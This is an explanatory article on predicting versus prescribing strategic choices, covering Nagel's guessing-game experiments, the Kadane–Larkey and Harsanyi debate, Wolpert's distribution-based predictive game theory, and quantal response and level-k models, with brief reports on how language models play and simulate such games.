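# Modelling other agents' strategies from few observations: predicting what agents will do and prescribing what they should do

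## What is the difference between prescribing a choice and predicting one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one agent gets depends on what other agents do, such as chess, wage bargaining, elections and arms races. Since the field's pioneering book, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, came out in 1944, people have used the theory both to work out what players should do and to predict what they will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with the example of a hunter who has lost sight of her partner. She can keep after a deer, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which she can catch alone. We can ask which animal she should pursue, and we can also ask which she will pursue.

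Predicting a choice and prescribing one require different information, and a sound answer to one question can be a bad answer to the other. The two are easy to confuse because they share much of the same mathematics. A simple guessing game shows the difference.

### A game with one rational answer

In a game economists call a beauty contest, each player writes down a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the other players' numbers. The player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, and players who tie split it. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick.

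A game consists of players, their strategies and their payoffs. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome; here it is the player's share of the prize. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action in every situation the player could face. A single round has only one situation, so a strategy is a number or, for a player who chooses at random, a fixed set of probabilities over numbers (a mixed strategy). Over several rounds, a strategy would need a guess for every possible history of earlier averages. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest.

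The guessing game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and a player can find it by ruling out numbers from the top. Even if everybody wrote 100, the target would only be 66.7, so a guess above 66.7 never does better than 66.7 and sometimes does worse. A rational player therefore rules out those numbers. If she also believes that the others are rational, she expects no guess above 66.7, which caps the target at two thirds of that, or 44.4. If she believes that the others believe this too, the cap falls to 29.6, and then to 19.8 with another level of belief. After *n* steps the cap is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ, which approaches 0, so 0 is the only number never ruled out. Each step requires one more assumption about what players believe about each other's beliefs. Game theorists call the infinite series of assumptions common knowledge of rationality.

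The economist Rosemarie Nagel (1995) gives a quicker proof in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Suppose that in some equilibrium somebody sometimes picks a positive number, and let *k* be the highest number that anyone picks. Two thirds of the average must then be below *k*, so a player who picks *k* could improve her chances by picking a smaller number. She is not playing a best response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who alone picks a higher number loses to the others.

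### What people guessed

Nagel also ran the game for money. In the two-thirds version, 67 people played in four sessions of 15 to 18, seated far apart. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round got 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. In the first round, the average guess was 36.73 and nobody guessed 0. One guess in ten was above 67, although the target can never be that high.

Two thirds of 36.73 is 24.5, and Nagel puts the best choice at "about 25". A more exact calculation includes the player's own guess in the average. If there are *M* players and the others average *Y*, the guess *x* that lands exactly on the target satisfies x = (2/3) × [(M − 1)Y + x] / M, which gives x = 2(M − 1)Y / (3M − 2). With 17 players and *Y* at 36.73, that comes to 24.0, so the correction hardly matters. The differences between sessions are larger. Session averages ran from 32.9 to 39.7, so the targets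 ran from about 22 to about 26.

A player who had done the full derivation and written 0 would have lost to anyone who guessed between 1 and the mid-40s. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, notes that few players chose 0 in the first round of a similar experiment and says players were right to avoid it. His rule is to reason one step ahead of the average player and no further. Among the many other groups whose first guesses he collected, Caltech students averaged 22, portfolio managers 24 and students in Singapore 46. Camerer is struck by how similar the groups are, but the gap is large for someone trying to win. With a target of 70% of the average, as in the version he describes, the best guess is about 15 against the Caltech students and about 32 against the Singapore students.

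The derivation is still correct about what follows if everyone is rational and everyone knows it. But the people in Nagel's classroom did not meet these conditions, so a player's rational choice there depended on predicting how far the others would fall short of them.

Players seem to understand this. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-person version of the game for £3, once against fellow students and once against two AI chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The rules and the prize stayed the same. The average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the chatbots, and the share of players choosing 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the eleven who chose 0 against the chatbots, six explained that they expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0. The evidence is somewhat weak, because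 everyone played against the humans first and may have learned in between. Without the one session that opened with this game, the difference in averages shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The direction still fits the idea that people choose by forecasting their opponents.

### Ought, is and advice

Most writers on decisions use only two categories, how people should choose and how they do choose. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, add a third for helping real people who want to choose better. If we adapt their division to games, normative theory describes what an ideally rational agent with given goals would choose. A predictive model assigns probabilities to what actual agents will do. Prescriptive advice recommends a choice to one real decision maker, given a forecast of what the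 others will do.

What Bell and colleagues call "descriptive" analysis is broader than prediction, because it also covers why people think as they do. They write about one person facing uncertainty, without opponents. Camerer makes the link to games, pointing out that players who want to play rationally need to know how others are likely to play. For each available action, an adviser can then multiply the payoff it would bring against each thing the others might do by the probability of their doing it, and add up the products. The adviser recommends the action with the highest total.

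In Nagel's classroom game, the winner is the player whose guess is closest to two-thirds of the average guess. The normative answer is 0, assuming common knowledge of rationality. The prediction is a wide spread of guesses averaging in the mid-30s. The advice to a newcomer who wants to win the 20-mark prize is to guess about 24, which is roughly two-thirds of that average.

A medical example in Bell and colleagues' chapter shows the same difference without any opponents. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of every 100 patients, treatment A kills 10 during treatment but leaves 38 alive after five years, while treatment B kills none at first and leaves 26 alive after five years. When the experimenters gave the figures as deaths, 61%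 preferred B, compared with 37% when they gave the same figures as survivors. In normative theory the wording should make no difference, but a predictive model that leaves it out will be wrong about many people. An adviser who has to choose a wording could try showing the patient both. When the experimenters did this, the choices were much closer to those made with the deaths wording alone, so even the fair presentation was not neutral in its effect.

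Bell and colleagues judge a normative model by whether it is an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, a descriptive model by how well it fits observed choices, and a prescriptive model by whether it helps people decide better. An argument against a model in one role therefore need not count against it in another. Rapoport (1992), in *Game Theory Defined*, separates the roles especially sharply, treating normative theory as a branch of mathematics whose results do not apply to forecasting people at all. Many economists do use equilibrium as a first approximation to behaviour, and whether they should is a separate dispute.

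### Goals, answers and scores

Fischhoff (2010), in *Judgment and decision making*, describes normative analysis as identifying the best course of action *given* the decision maker's values. A forecaster seldom knows those values in advance, even in a laboratory where the experimenter sets the prize. Nagel ran other sessions in which the target was four thirds of the average, so guesses climbed, and from the second round on the best reply was 100. By the fourth round 68% of players chose it. Some of the rest wrote that they were trying to drag the average back down, or that a prize split so many ways was too small to make the obvious answer worth giving. These players understood the game but had goals other than winning it.

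The pattern is stronger in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Camerer reports that people reject offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time. Rejecting such an offer is always a mistake if the goal is to earn money, but it may be a reasonable way to punish an insult, and a forecaster who sees only the refusal has to work out whether it was a mistake or a punishment. Bell and colleagues doubt that people even have orderly preferences for an analyst to uncover, and they think an adviser and client often have to build the preferences together. If they are right, a "goal" that a forecaster infers from behaviour may be only a useful summary of that behaviour.

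Prescriptions and predictions also differ in form. A normative analysis ends in a recommended action, or in several when a game has more than one equilibrium. The hunters, for example, have two equilibria in which neither randomizes: both go for the deer, or both go for hares. A forecast of behaviour should end in a probability distribution. The standard deviation of Nagel's first-round guesses was about 20 points, so a forecaster who expected 37 from everybody would have been right about the average but wrong about nearly every person. The rules of this game are unusual in making the average most of what matters for advice. In the ultimatum game, a proposer needs to know how likely each offer is to be refused, and she can learn little about that from an average.

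AI systems that stand in for human subjects often give less varied responses than people do. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on predicting people's choices in games and their answers to surveys. Among the best-ranked models, the general-purpose ones reproduced only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation.

A player wants payoff and a forecaster wants accuracy, and it is possible to achieve either without the other. Huang and colleagues tested both in the two-thirds game by asking each model to simulate people's first guesses and, separately, to play to win against records of human players. The model whose simulated guesses came closest to the human spread was a small one trained on social-science data, and it won 2% of its sessions. The most successful players, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, won 17%, but their simulated guesses were roughly twice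 as far from the human spread. The two tests also differed in that the models could see the averages of earlier rounds when they played to win. Still, the result makes sense because most people in a large group lose any given round, so a faithful imitation of a typical player mostly loses too.

In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, by contrast, some students made bad forecasts and still earned the best possible payoff. They guessed 0 because they expected the chatbots to guess 0, but both chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, guessed 50. In a group of three with two guesses at 50, a guess of 0 puts the target at 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50, so the students won. Any other guess below 50 would also have won. Their forecast might suit later models better, since GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 are now very old, and *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of experiments of this kind,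 reports that language models play this game closer to equilibrium than people do.

### Learning from a few moves

To learn from a move, a forecaster needs a set of hypotheses about the player and a probability for each before the move, called the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed move under a given hypothesis. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the probabilities after the move. Suppose a forecaster gives a stranger a 20% chance of being a committed equilibrium player and an 80% chance of being like Nagel's subjects, about 6% of whom guessed below 10 when the target was a half or two thirds of the average. The stranger guesses below 10. The posterior for "equilibrium player" is 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.06), or 81%. One move raises the probability this much because an equilibrium player is far more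 likely to guess below 10 than someone like Nagel's subjects.

Forecasters often have few moves to learn from. Sometimes the game is new and will be played only once, so the forecaster has just the rules and perhaps some record of how the same person behaved elsewhere. Huang and colleagues test models with the rules alone and also with a person's first moves in other games.

The forecaster may instead have only a few rounds of a stranger's play. In one of Nagel's sessions the median guess went 33, 29, 14, 10. A person whose guesses fall like that might be reasoning a fixed number of steps ahead from the last average, or she might be following a cruder rule of aiming lower relative to the last average whenever her previous guess was too high. Nagel came to prefer the cruder rule, which matched 73% of the changes she examined. But she had data from more than a hundred players, and four guesses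 from one stranger would rarely be enough to decide between the two explanations.

The remaining kind of scarcity can occur even in an enormous dataset. A strategy covers every situation a player may face, but the recorded moves may all come from one or two. Ten thousand guesses from a game where the target is two thirds of the average include none from a game where the target is four thirds. When Nagel ran the four-thirds version, where the only equilibria are everyone at 0 and everyone at 100, the median first guess was 66. The two-thirds guesses alone give no reason to expect that number. However, people in these games seem to start from 50 and multiply by the fraction once or twice, which is the idea behind what economists call level-k models. In the four-thirds game, that rule gives 67 after one step and 89 after two. Nagel proposed the rule after seeing both sets of guesses, so it was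 not a true forecast. Still, the 67 came from a hypothesis about how people reason, and collecting more two-thirds guesses would not have produced it.

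## Is a game's equilibrium a forecast of how it will be played?

Nobody played the Nash equilibrium in the first round of Nagel's guessing game. Economists still use equilibrium to forecast play in many other settings, and one unusual game doesn't show that they shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a "predictive interpretation" of game theory, in which a game's equilibria are the outcomes one would expect when people play it.

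To see what such a forecast involves, suppose two manufacturers must each adopt one of two incompatible technical standards, A or B, without consulting each other. If they choose differently, their products don't work together and both get 0. Player 1 prefers that both use A, and player 2 prefers that both use B. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
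|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players picking A is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get 0. Both picking B is an equilibrium for the same reason. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player picks her own favourite with probability 2/3. Player 2 then picks A a third of the time, so player 1 averages 2/3 whether she picks A (2 × 1/3) or B (1 × 2/3) and has no reason to change. The same holds for player 2. The players pick different standards five times in nine, and each averages 2/3, which is less than the 1 she would get if both used the other player's favourite.

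A forecast that the players will be "in equilibrium" rules out no outcome here, since the mixed equilibrium gives all four combinations of moves some chance. It also gives no probabilities for the three equilibria. Wolpert and Bono, in *Distribution-Valued Solution Concepts*, object more generally that equilibrium forecasts implicitly assign zero probability to strategies outside the set of equilibria and no relative probabilities to those inside it.

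### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, attack the whole search for solutions of this kind. They start from the subjective view of probability, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief and can apply to a one-off event such as a rival's next move. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, sets out their argument. A player should judge how likely the other players are to make each move, and then choose the action with the highest expected payoff. No principle of rationality determines which probabilities she should hold. Whether the others are rational, whether they think she is, and what they want are empirical questions, which she should answer with whatever evidence she has about how these people behave.

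Nash equilibrium has no special place in this procedure, and neither does any other "solution concept", the field's name for a rule that picks out certain strategies as the solution of a game. Some of game theory's standard categories also matter less. Textbooks treat two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, separately because an equilibrium strategy there guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time guarantees breaking even on average. But a player who believes that her opponent plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, should play paper every time. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, she expects 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round. She would reason the same way if the game were not zero-sum. Kadane and Larkey think that the difference between playing once and playing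 repeatedly becomes *more* important on their view, which makes sense because earlier rounds are evidence about the opponent.

Players can all follow this advice, each making the best choice given her beliefs, and still not end up in an equilibrium. For example, if player 1 expects player 2 to pick A, and player 2 expects player 1 to pick B, both get 0. *Equilibrium, Common Knowledge, and Optimal Sequential Decisions* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) recounts DeGroot and Kadane's 1983 argument that the same can happen when players move in sequence.

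In an immediate reply, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1982) objects that Kadane and Larkey discard important information: the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Solution concepts are attempts to work out what follows from that information. He adds that even when players don't expect complete rationality from each other, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

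Common knowledge of rationality, if it held, would settle the guessing game, because it leaves 0 as the only guess. It helps very little in the standards game. Player 1 can reason that player 2 will pick A because player 2 expects her to pick A, and so on without end, with everybody rational at every step. Player 2 can reason the same way about B. Neither has ignored anything that Harsanyi wants included, yet they still get a payoff of 0. An equilibrium also requires the players' expectations to match, and rationality alone doesn't ensure that. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes how Harsanyi handled beliefs in games where players are unsure of each other's attributes. He required the players' beliefs to fit together, as though chance had drawn the players from populations with commonly known proportions of each type, which is a lot to assume about two strangers.

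A player can also be uncertain whether the others are rational. Suppose a newcomer joins 16 people in Nagel's game and believes with probability *p* that all 16 will write 0. Otherwise, she expects them to guess as Nagel's subjects did. Suppose also that, in that case, a guess of 24 wins one time in four and a guess of 0 never wins. If all 16 write 0, she gets a seventeenth of the prize by also writing 0 and nothing by writing 24. Writing 0 is therefore worth *p*/17 of the prize to her and writing 24 is worth (1 − *p*)/4, so 0 is better only if *p* is above 81%. Harsanyi's information belongs in her calculation as a probability, which is how Kadane and Larkey's method would treat it.

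Kadane and Larkey's advice takes the probabilities as given, but somebody facing strangers in a new game has little evidence to base them on. Spohn's *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* defends a similar position and calls other people "just as much parts of the outer world as anything else". That works formally, but an opponent, unlike most of the outer world, may be forecasting the player who is forecasting her, and evidence about her past behaviour can become outdated once she notices what the other player is doing. Harsanyi's more modest claim seems right here, since most of Nagel's players did at least avoid the numbers that the first step towards 0 rules out.

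Three notes on the exchange followed the next year in a single issue of the journal. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983) calls the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but argues that their differences matter to managers. *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1983) adds some empirical results. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983), which is mainly about bidding, makes the most practical suggestion. It proposes models in which competitors respond partly to a rational analysis of the situation and partly to other things.

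### The confusion of "is" and "ought"

Kadane and Larkey (1983), in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, argue that researchers often confuse statements about how people should decide with those about how they do. They attribute this confusion to the special difficulties of studying thought scientifically, and its persistence to poor testing of models. They think the confusion has held back both prediction and advice.

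In the guessing game, a theorist who predicts 0 and sees much higher guesses can say that the players made mistakes. If somebody then points out that writing 0 would have lost, the theorist can reply that 0 only describes what fully rational people would do among themselves. Each reply is reasonable alone, but if the theorist switches between them, no result can count against the theory. Theorists can avoid this by stating in advance whether a theory is meant to predict what people will do, advise them, or describe fully rational play.

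The charge fits Harsanyi less well, because he calls solution concepts normative but openly argues that they are useful for forming expectations. Experiments can test that claim. Shubik (1983) responded to the paper in the same issue, in *Comment on "The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts"*.

### When equilibrium is a reasonable forecast

An equilibrium requires players' expectations to match, so it is a better forecast where something brings those expectations into line. Experience can do this, as it did in Nagel's sessions, where guesses moved towards equilibrium over four rounds. Whether learning leads to equilibrium in general is a hard question. Even when it does, chance events can determine which equilibrium the players reach. If pairs of manufacturers in many towns play the standards game for years, some towns may settle on A and others on B. A forecaster who knows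 nothing of a town's history can be confident that it has settled on a standard without knowing which one.

Talking beforehand can also help. If the manufacturers agree on A, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so no court needs to enforce it. But two firms that agree to keep prices high may each gain by quietly undercutting the other. Equilibrium is therefore a fair guide to which agreements will last without enforcement, but a poorer guide to which agreement people will make. The manufacturers, for example, want different ones.

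Competition sometimes moves play toward equilibrium without anybody reasoning about it. Firms that keep setting bad prices lose money and shut down, and the survivors may end up playing close to equilibrium. This process is slow, and it affects only the game in which people actually compete. The portfolio managers whose guesses Camerer collected came from a highly competitive business, but they were still far from equilibrium the first time they played an unfamiliar guessing game.

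### A probability for every strategy profile

Two strangers who play a new game once have no shared experience, agreement or competitive pressure to guide them. In *A Predictive Theory of Games*, Wolpert (2018) proposes forecasting their behaviour as a scientist would forecast that of any other physical system, using a probability distribution over all possibilities. He calls this Predictive Game Theory.

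The unknown is the strategy profile, meaning one strategy for each player. Write *q* for a profile, *x* for a combination of moves, and *I* for everything that the analyst knows about the game and the players. Then *q*(*x*) is the probability of the moves *x* if the players use the profile *q*, and *P*(*q* | *I*) is the analyst's probability for that profile. (With infinitely many profiles it is a probability density.) The forecast is

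P(x | I) = ∫ q(x) P(q | I) dq.

For each profile *q*, the analyst multiplies the probability of *x* under *q* by the probability that the players are using *q*, then adds up the results. The formula separates any randomness in the players' own choices, which is in *q*, from the analyst's ignorance about the players, which is in *P*(*q* | *I*).

Suppose an analyst knows that the two manufacturers are rational and that they have settled on a standard, but has no idea which. She gives each of the two pure equilibria a probability of 1/2, so she forecasts a 50% chance that both pick A, a 50% chance that both pick B, and no chance that they differ. Each manufacturer therefore has a 50% chance of picking A.

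Against somebody who picks A half the time, as the analyst forecasts for each player, player 1 expects 2 × 1/2 = 1 from A and 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 from B, so her best response is A for certain. Player 2's best response is B for certain. Neither does this in the forecast, even though the analyst is sure that both are rational. If each player did respond to the analyst's 50% figure for the other, they would pick A and B and get 0, a result the analyst considers impossible. The players do better because they know which standard they have settled on and the analyst doesn't. A sound forecast can therefore have rational players failing to best-respond to each other, and Wolpert shows that it typically does when the analyst spreads her probability over several equilibria.

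The forecast also links the two players' moves. At first, the analyst gives player 2 a 50% chance of picking A. Once she sees player 1 pick A, that rises to 100%. The players choose independently, and the link exists only in what the analyst knows. If she treated the moves as unrelated and multiplied the probabilities, using each player's 50% chance of picking A, she would wrongly forecast a 50% chance of a mismatch. Someone who pooled the records of a hundred such pairs could make a similar mistake by seeing that player 1s chose A only half the time and concluding that they were irrational.

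### Choosing a single prediction

When an analyst has to commit to one answer, decision theory requires a loss function, a rule that measures how bad each possible error would be. The best prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss. To predict the average guess in Nagel's game, for example, she should choose the mean of her distribution if she wants to minimise squared error, or the median if she wants to minimise the absolute size of the error.

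The best prediction can depend on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose a supplier must stock parts for standard A or B before two manufacturers choose between them. He thinks there is a 0.6 probability that both will pick A and a 0.4 probability that both will pick B. Stocking B when they pick A costs him 1, because A parts are easy to get later, while stocking A when they pick B costs him 3. The expected cost is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if he stocks A and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if he stocks B. He should therefore stock B, although a journalist who only wants to be right should predict A, the more likely outcome.

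Wolpert concludes that the long argument over which equilibrium concept is correct is moot, because a distribution and a loss function together typically give one best prediction for any game. This seems too strong. Game theorists who tried to narrow down the set of equilibria wanted to know what the players would do, and the supplier's storage costs don't help answer that. An analyst using Wolpert's approach still faces their question when deciding how much probability each equilibrium deserves. A loss function also doesn't always break ties. If the two standards each have a 50% probability, an analyst who only cares about being right has two equally good predictions.

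The distribution is more useful than any single prediction drawn from it. A regulator who could pay to publicise a recommended standard, for example, needs to know how often the manufacturers would otherwise choose different standards. This never happens in the pure equilibria, but happens five times in nine in the mixed one. If she gives the mixed equilibrium a probability of 25%, the chance of a mismatch is 0.25 × 5/9, or about 14%, and she can weigh that against the cost. She couldn't calculate this chance from a list of equilibria without probabilities.

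Wolpert and Bono (2013), in *Predicting Behavior in Unstructured Bargaining with a Probability Distribution*, apply the idea to bargaining with no fixed order of offers. John Nash had derived a single outcome for such bargaining from a few axioms, but experiments typically produce many outcomes. Wolpert and Bono reinterpret some of Nash's axioms as statements about what the analyst doesn't know. For example, she doesn't know how rescaling the payoffs would change the relative chances of two outcomes. These axioms lead to a distribution over outcomes. If the analyst also treats the bargainers symmetrically, the most likely outcome is Nash's solution, the equilibrium-style answer, though for many loss functions it is still not the best prediction.

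### What the entropic prior assumes

All of this depends on where *P*(*q* | *I*) comes from. Wolpert starts with a prior based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The entropy of a profile is S(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x), which is 0 when the moves are certain and highest when every combination is equally likely. The prior probability of a profile is proportional to exp(αS(q)), where α is a nonnegative constant, so profiles with more randomness start out more probable. This choice is meant to be cautious, because a spread-out distribution adds the least information beyond what the analyst has. Wolpert also cites the method's success in statistical physics, but that success involves enormous numbers of particles and is weak evidence about two manufacturers.

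Wolpert's *Statistical prediction of the outcome of a game* gives an example of how the prior can affect a prediction. Two fully rational players each get 2 if both pick A, 1 if both pick B, and 0 otherwise. The equilibria are both picking A, both picking B, and a mixed equilibrium in which each picks A a third of the time. The pure equilibria have an entropy of 0 and the mixed one 1.27, counting both players. With α at 1, their weights are 1, 1 and 3.57, so the mixed equilibrium has a probability of 64% and the other two 18% each. The formula for *P*(*x* | *I*) then gives a 46% chance that both players pick B and a 25% chance that both pick A.

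So the forecast has two rational people with identical interests ending up with the worse option almost twice as often as the better one, which is hard to believe. This happens because the prior does not weight the equilibria by their payoffs, and because the mixed equilibrium, which the prior favours, has both players picking B most of the time. The forecast also depends heavily on the constant α. The mixed equilibrium's probability is 33% if α is 0 and 86% if α is 2, and Wolpert describes the choice of α as a subtle problem.

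He defends favouring spread-out equilibria by arguing that players who learn and adapt should find them more easily than a single precise combination of moves. In this game the opposite seems more likely. If one player picks A slightly more than a third of the time, the other does better by always picking A, which gives the first player a reason to pick A even more often. Small departures from the mixed equilibrium therefore push the players towards a pure one.

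The prior also depends on how the analyst lists the moves. With no information about the players, it gives every listed move the same probability, so B gets 1/2. If the B standard comes in two colours and the analyst lists them separately, the probability of B rises to 2/3, although nothing about the players has changed. This is an old problem for attempts to derive probabilities from ignorance, and it raises the 1982 dispute again. Harsanyi (1983), in *Bayesian decision theory, subjective and objective probabilities, and acceptance of empirical hypotheses*, wanted rational criteria for choosing priors and discussed maximum entropy as one of them, whereas Kadane and Larkey held that no standard of rationality supplies a player's probabilities about other people.

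For players who are less than fully rational, Wolpert adds a likelihood that fixes how well each player does against the others. He borrows the scale from quantal response equilibrium, a model of people who choose better actions more often but not always. The forecast then depends on payoffs, and no profile is impossible in advance as long as the analyst is unsure where the players are on the scale. Wolpert's formula does not require a prior based on entropy, and he says that other priors deserve study. An analyst with records of how people have played similar games could build her prior from those instead.

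## How do models of imperfect players turn a game into a forecast?

Behavioural game theorists use models of imperfect players to get a probability for each outcome of a game, rather than a list of equilibria. Such a model takes the game's payoffs and a few parameters describing the players, and gives a probability for each move. A Nash equilibrium assumes that players always choose a best response and are right about how the others will play. Economists who apply it usually also assume that players care only about their own money. A model can relax any of these assumptions, and one small game is enough to show how this changes the forecast.

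### Matching pennies with a large prize

Row picks Top or Bottom while Column picks Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. In each cell below, Row's prize in cents comes first.

| | Column picks Left | Column picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Row picks Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Row does better in the Top-Left and Bottom-Right cells, and Column does better in the other two. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because one player always wants to switch. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, and a player mixes between two actions only when they have the same expected payoff.

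Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Top and *q* the probability that Column plays Left. Column expects 40p + 80(1 − p) from Left and 80p + 40(1 − p) from Right, and these are equal when *p* is 1/2. Row expects 320q + 40(1 − q) from Top and 40q + 80(1 − q) from Bottom, and these are equal when *q* is 1/8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight.

Row should play Top only half the time, even though it might bring her 320, because her probability of playing Top has to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right, and his indifference depends only on his own prizes. If she played Top more often, he would always play Right, and then she would do better with Bottom. The 320 affects how Column plays. If it were 80, he would play Left half the time. Raising it to 320 makes him play Left less often, so that Top is no better for Row than Bottom.

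Goeree and Holt tested this in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001) with 50 economics students at the University of Virginia, who played once for money. Of the 25 Row players, 24 (96%) chose Top. Of the 25 Column players, 4 (16%) chose Left. The equilibrium prediction was close for Column but very far off for Row.

Goeree and Holt also varied the Top-Left prize for Row. When the prize was 80, which makes the game symmetric, 48% of Row players chose Top and 48% of Column players chose Left. When it was 44, 8% chose Top and 80% chose Left. The equilibrium prediction for Top is 50% in all three versions, so Goeree and Holt conclude that it matches behavior in the symmetric version only by coincidence.

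Allowing for attitudes to risk doesn't improve the forecast for Row. Column can only get 40 or 80, so he is indifferent when Row plays Top half the time, however much he dislikes risk. Row's dislike of risk would change the forecast for Column. If she valued money by its square root, he would play Left 18% of the time. Experience doesn't remove Row players' tendency to favour Top either. Goeree and Holt cite experiments on a similar game in which it persisted after as many as 50 rounds, and *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) describes such own-payoff effects as robustly confirmed.

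### Choosing better actions more often

Psychologists once asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People made more mistakes when the two were close. Economists borrowed the idea for choices between actions, with expected payoff in place of brightness. The usual formula is the logit response, in which the probability of an action *a* is

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)).

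Here *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff from *a*, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The parameter λ is the precision. At λ = 0 the player ignores payoffs and picks every action equally often. As λ grows without limit, the probability that she picks the best action approaches 1.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, derive the formula by adding a random disturbance to each payoff and having the player choose the action with the higher total. The disturbance can represent carelessness or something that matters to the player but that the analyst can't see. In this model, players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them.

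A player's logit response depends on their beliefs about the other player, since those beliefs affect *u*(*a*). McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assume these beliefs are correct. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the other's actual noisy play, correctly anticipating how often the other makes mistakes.

In the matching game, Top pays Row 320q − 40 cents more than Bottom on average, and Left pays Column 40 − 80p cents more than Right. The equilibrium is the pair of probabilities that satisfies both

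p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(320q − 40)))

and

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(40 − 80p))).

We use λ = 0.05 for illustration, with prize money measured in cents. At this precision, a player is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action worth 20 cents more than another. The equations have no neat solution, but we can solve them by trial and error. If Row plays Top 90% of the time, Column's noisy response is to play Left 17% of the time, and Row's noisy response to that is to play Top only 67% of the time, so 90% is too high. Starting from 80% gives 23% for Left and then 85% for Top, so 80% is too low. Both equations hold when Row plays Top 82% of the time and Column plays Left 22% of the time.

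This forecast gets the direction right and is much closer than Nash equilibrium for Row, but it is still too low. If each Row player had an 82% chance of choosing Top, at least 24 out of 25 would do so only about 4% of the time. The forecast is too low because the model assumes Row knows that Column mostly plays Right. She therefore expects Top to pay only 30 cents more than Bottom, and at this precision she often makes the wrong choice when the difference is that small.

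No precision λ shared by both players gives the observed 96% for Top. When λ is 0, both players ignore payoffs and choose each action half the time. As λ rises, the probability of Top climbs to a peak of about 85%, near λ = 0.03, and then falls back towards the Nash figure of 50%, where both players respond perfectly to payoffs. The probability of Left falls throughout, from 50% to 12.5%. However, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the model can match any behaviour if the noise is less restricted.

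McKelvey and Palfrey show that as the errors in a logit model shrink, the forecast approaches a Nash equilibrium, and that in nearly all games this process selects only one. An analyst can therefore use it to choose between equilibria instead of relying on her own judgment.

The value of the precision parameter λ depends on the units of payment. If λ is 0.05 with prizes in cents, it must be 5 with prizes in dollars. An analyst who entered the prizes in dollars but left λ at 0.05 would forecast that people choose almost at random. Adding 100 cents to every prize changes nothing, but doubling every prize has the same effect as doubling λ. The model therefore predicts that people make fewer mistakes when more money is at stake, which is plausible, but the predicted effect can be too strong. Goeree and colleagues discuss a game in which the prizes double at every stage, and players at the last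 stage still chose the worse action a quarter of the time. For that game, Goeree and colleagues use a rule based on the ratios of payoffs instead of their differences.

### Thinking a limited number of steps

Another possibility is that Row chooses well but is wrong about Column. The level-k model turns the pattern in Nagel's guessing game into a general rule. A level-0 player picks every action equally often. A level-1 player gives a best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives a best response to level 1, and so on. If s₀ is the level-0 strategy and BR means "best response to", then

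sₖ = BR(sₖ₋₁).

The parameters are the share of players at each level, and the forecast is the average of the levels' strategies, weighted by those shares.

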